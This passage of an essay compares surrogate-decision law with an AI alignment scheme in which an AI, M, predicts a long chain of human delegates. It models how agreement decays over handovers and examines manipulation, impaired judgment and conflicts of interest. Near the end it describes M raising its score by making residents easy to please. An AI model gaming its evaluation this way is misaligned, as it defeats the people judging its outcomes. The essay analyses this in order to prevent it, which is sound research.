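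Courts have the strongest powers. Under the model law, relatives, clinicians and others with an interest in the patient's welfare can ask a judge to block a decision or remove a surrogate. An English court can require an attorney to produce reports and records. It can also revoke the power of attorney if the patient can no longer do so and the attorney acts, or proposes to act, outside her authority or against the patient's best interests. Doctors may continue life-sustaining treatment while the court decides, even if the attorney has refused it.

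Most of these checks are better at catching a surrogate who is disloyal, dangerous or absent than one who is mistaken. The model law requires the surrogate to put the patient's wishes and interests before her own. But it protects her from liability for any decision she makes in good faith, even an unreasonable one, so that she can carry out unusual wishes without fear. If the daughter sincerely misjudges what her father would want, she will probably pass every check unless someone else has evidence of his wishes. Oversight therefore does little to stop the ordinary mistakes that could build up along a chain of delegates.

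### How quickly agreement can fade

In a simple model, one person answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the father would want the ventilator, and each later person tries to pass that answer on. Each of them preserves the answer they received with probability p and reverses it with probability 1 − p. Errors in the model are independent, and a "yes" is as likely to be reversed as a "no".

Let A(n) be the chance that the answer after n links matches the first person's. It will match after one more link if it matched before and the link preserves it, or if it was wrong before and the link reverses it back:

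A(n + 1) = p × A(n) + (1 − p) × (1 − A(n))

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides and rearranging gives

A(n + 1) − 1/2 = (2p − 1) × (A(n) − 1/2)

So each link multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 2p − 1. Before any handover the answers match for certain, which means that A(0) = 1 and the advantage is 1/2. After n links,

A(n) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2p − 1)ⁿ

| Chance that each link preserves the answer | Number of links | Agreement with the first person |
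|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2 | 56.5% |
| 68% | 3 | 52.3% |
| 99% | 100 | About 57% |
| 99.99% | 3,650 | About 74% |

Surrogates are right 68% of the time on average. If the daughter guesses her father's answer with that accuracy, and her husband guesses hers equally well, he matches the father only 56.5% of the time. Both guesses are right in 0.68² ≈ 46% of cases, and two mistakes happen to cancel out in another 0.32² ≈ 10%. The husband might do better by ignoring his wife's view and recalling what the father told him. This is a good reason for the law to look for people who knew the patient.

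The last row covers ten years of daily handovers, with one reversal in every 10,000 handovers. To reach 90% agreement over the same period, Ruth could have only about one reversal in every 33,000.

Shorter steps aren't automatically safer. If each daily handover has a 99.99% chance of preserving the answer, a year of them preserves it about 96.5% of the time. If Ruth could hand over directly to the person she will be next year with more than 96.5% reliability, ten yearly handovers would preserve the answer more often than 3,650 daily ones.

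### Where the formula misleads

The formula counts every change of mind as an error, even when it is an improvement. Suppose Ruth thinks that a newly discovered form of life doesn't matter morally, and a later delegate disagrees after learning that it can suffer. The purpose of the chain is to find improvements like this, so a chain that always agreed with Ruth would be useless, however reliable it was.

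The scheme also has H1 and H2 each use their own judgment to decide whom to trust, without asking them to copy anything. The formula fits better when Ruth has a commitment she would want every delegate to keep, such as never deceiving people for convenience. Even then, someone has to distinguish a delegate who has lost the commitment from one who has found a good reason to revise it, which is as hard as telling growth from loss in one person.

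Errors may also lean in one direction. If each of 100 links has a 1% chance of turning a refusal of treatment into an acceptance, and no link ever turns it back, the refusal survives with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%, which is worse than a coin toss. The formula's floor of 50% exists only because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A steady drift toward comfort or self-importance could therefore do more damage than the table suggests.

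If errors cluster, the result can be much better. Suppose that 90% of chains never make a mistake, while in the other 10% every link has a 10% chance of reversing the answer. The average error rate is again 1% per link. After 100 links, the good chains still agree with the first person and the bad ones are no better than chance, so overall agreement is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

instead of 57%. In this case, it would be more useful to identify the bad chains early than to make every link slightly more reliable.

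Later delegates could also correct earlier mistakes. Say a link turns a right answer into a wrong one 1% of the time, and turns a wrong answer back into a right one 10% of the time, perhaps because delegates reread what Ruth wrote at the start. In the long run, the share of right answers settles at

0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 91%

however long the chain becomes. Even fairly infrequent corrections prevent the slow decline in the table, as long as delegates have something besides their predecessor's opinion to check against.

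The table shows that a handover can seem almost perfectly safe to everyone involved and still be too unreliable to repeat thousands of times without correction. It does not forecast how the scheme would perform.

### Small errors and ordinary life

*Eliciting latent knowledge* replies that ordinary life carries the same risk, and that people using the scheme could be just as cautious about how they change. The comparison is fair about drift, since a woman can become selfish over ten years without any AI. But in ordinary life she has friends who may object, and her mistakes mostly affect the people around her. In the scheme, M predicts the whole series before anyone has lived through it, then uses the last person's verdict to choose what a powerful AI does today.

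Ruth will still be there tomorrow, though, and M can start again from the person she has become. A wrong prediction about the 3,000th delegate therefore does harm only through what M does in the meantime. That is reassuring if M spends today keeping people safe and gathering resources, but much less so if M does something irreversible.

Delegates can also choose a machine instead of a later self. The researchers allow this, but their priority is to keep people who prefer the cautious path from becoming irrelevant. In a long chain, one such choice could remove humans from every later step. Ruth might never have made that choice herself, just as the father never chose his son-in-law.

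### Manipulation nobody notices

Even an honest M may be unable to warn Ruth that someone has manipulated her. It can tell her that the person on camera is alive and that nobody has faked the video. But if a carefully chosen advertisement changes her values in a way she has no concepts for, the narrow kind of honesty the scheme assumes doesn't help her distinguish that manipulation from a random event.

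The researchers reason that subtle manipulation is rare by default because it requires someone to select their actions very carefully. They would therefore have M average over futures that look equally good beforehand, as in the case of the paperclip marketer's advertisement.

This fails if every future M considers contains the same manipulation. If the marketer has already bought the airtime, Ruth may see the same thing whatever M does. M would also have to consider what the marketer could have done differently. The researchers aren't sure M could answer such questions, and think this might remain an open problem even if someone solves honesty. An M less sophisticated than the marketer might also have to reason in general terms about what a manipulator would try, which they call plausible but far from certain.

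Averaging would also discount rare insights. In one future out of 1,000, a conversation might show Ruth that she has been wrong about something important for years. If she reached that conclusion in no other future, M would give it about as little weight as it gives the paperclips.

American lawyers have faced a similar problem with advance directives. The model law forbids coercion and fraud but leaves out "undue influence", a broader term that could cover subtler pressure. The drafters considered it too subjective and cited the criticism that people use it to attack unconventional relationships and choices. Leaving it out allows some manipulation to protect people whose wishes are unusual but genuine. M would have to make the same trade-off without a court to hear Ruth's side.

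### Unfamiliar conditions

Ruth's judgment could deteriorate without anyone manipulating her. Averaging doesn't help with an atmosphere that slowly damages people's reasoning, so the researchers want M to favor familiar conditions. M could do this without understanding the harm, by shielding people from some kinds of change or agreeing with other AI systems to change things slowly.

They don't want M to simply favor whatever would happen if it did nothing, because that future may include manipulation by other people. They also see unfamiliar conditions as a general challenge of fast technological change, rather than an alignment failure in itself. They may be right about the cause, but if impaired people became delegates, the damage would still affect M's goals.

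Doctors can often recognize impaired judgment because they aren't impaired themselves. A patient who is delirious from an infection may believe she is thinking clearly. Under the model law, doctors can no longer rely on the earlier finding that she lacked capacity once the infection clears. If they still think she lacks it, they have to assess her again.

In a chain, the person best placed to judge H500 is H499, who has been living in almost the same conditions, so each delegate might find the next one normal. M could compare distant delegates with people who stayed in familiar conditions, much as a doctor compares a delirious patient with a healthy one. But those people would lack whatever the delegates had learned, so a difference between the two groups wouldn't show which was right.

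### Delegates with a stake in the answer

If each world's score depends on how satisfied its own residents are, M can raise the score either by earning resources in a competitive economy or by making Ruth's successors easy to please, which might be easier. The researchers therefore want someone other than a world's residents to judge it, so that M gains nothing by making the residents easy to please.

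That creates a different problem, because a judge may prefer the world she lives in. Suppose a delegate from world A would, on reflection, give A 6 points and B 8. If she adds 3 points to her own world, A gets 9 and ranks first. If residents rated only their own worlds and all added 3 points, the scores would be 9 and 11, and B would correctly win. But M could exploit that arrangement by making residents easy to please.

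In his online replies about the scheme, Christiano worried that people would look for any sign that a possible future was theirs and prefer that future. If they always did, M could never lose by leaving them badly prepared, so it would have little reason to gather resources for them. He saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation between judges and residents.

Medical surrogates can have a stake too. The father's daughter may inherit his house, and every month of care may reduce what is left. She may also be exhausted from visiting him while raising children. If she asks the doctors to stop treatment, she and the doctors may not know how much the inheritance or her exhaustion influenced her.

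To prevent conflicts of interest, the model law generally bars nursing-home owners and staff from deciding for a resident. Residents depend on the home for almost everything, so the drafters think someone independent should speak for them, even though they don't consider owners and staff untrustworthy. Harvard Health lists a similar rule in Connecticut that also covers hospital employees.

Both rules make an exception for relatives, and the model law doesn't disqualify a surrogate because she will inherit. Heirs are usually the spouse and children, whom most patients would choose as surrogates. A ban on heirs would exclude a few who want the money, but also the surrogates who know the patient best. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* addresses motive directly. Nobody deciding whether life-sustaining treatment is in a patient's best interests may be "motivated by a desire to bring about his death".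 This rule is sensible but hard to enforce against someone with mixed motives.

There is little evidence on how often a personal stake changes surrogates' decisions, and what exists doesn't always show a shift toward ending treatment. In interviews by Batteux and colleagues, the burden of care led some people to favor less treatment, while fear of losing a partner led others to favor more. The decisions were imagined, but they suggest that love can bias a surrogate as much as exhaustion does.

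In 1996, Covinsky and colleagues used data from the American SUPPORT project to study families under financial strain. Economic hardship went with a somewhat stronger preference for comfort over longer life, but it didn't make patients and surrogates disagree more often or shift their disagreements in one direction. Patients may have worried about the cost as much as their families did. These findings are mildly reassuring about surrogates, although the preferences people state in interviews may not match what they do at the bedside, and paying medical bills isn't the same as expecting an inheritance.

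We can't infer much from these findings about how strongly a delegate would favor her own world. A surrogate might gain or lose a house, while a delegate might be deciding whether she will ever have existed. It would help if she didn't know which world was hers, but she is supposed to question M about what happens to people in each world, and she would probably recognize her own from the answers.

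### Checks that could still work without Ruth

Unlike a patient in a coma, Ruth is awake when M acts and can refuse. The model law lets patients reject a default surrogate even if they don't understand the treatment, and Ruth could have the same right. If M described the final delegate and Ruth found that person alarming, she could stop M from following the delegate. She might sometimes reject a wiser person out of fear, but that does little harm while M's main task is to keep people safe.

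Ten years later, the Ruth who agreed to the scheme has become someone else, and nobody is left to object from her point of view. Medicine often has to protect people who can't object, and it relies on limits they set earlier and on other people who can challenge the surrogate.

Limits set in advance should carry over best. Ruth could follow the Michigan rule and authorize only certain kinds of onward delegation, such as handovers to her own later selves but not to a machine. She could also borrow from the English rule on deputies and give distant delegates less power. For example, they might be able to stop M from doing something irreversible but not order M to do it. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of using distant wishes mainly as warnings. Limiting delegates this way would waste some of what they had learned, and it wouldn't help where waiting also causes irreversible harm.

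Ruth could also leave a record for later delegates to check their decisions against, as default surrogates can check theirs against what they remember of the patient. The correction formula shows how valuable this could be. But if the record always prevailed, the delegates couldn't improve on her, so it should probably cover only a few commitments.

A second opinion is harder to arrange here than in medicine. Under the model law, the clinician who confirms a finding of incapacity can't be the one who made it, or a relative of that clinician. But M predicts what every delegate thinks, so consulting ten delegates amounts to querying M ten times. An independent opinion would have to come from a separately built AI, which might still share M's faults if its developers used similar data and methods.

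Court review would only partly carry over. People affected by M's actions could bring complaints, as a patient's relatives can, but judges have no standard for deciding whether a delegate is right about the distant future. A court could still check whether each handover met Ruth's conditions and whether anyone had threatened or deceived the person making it. Like the checks on surrogates, this review would be more likely to catch a delegate who had been drugged than one who was sincerely wrong.
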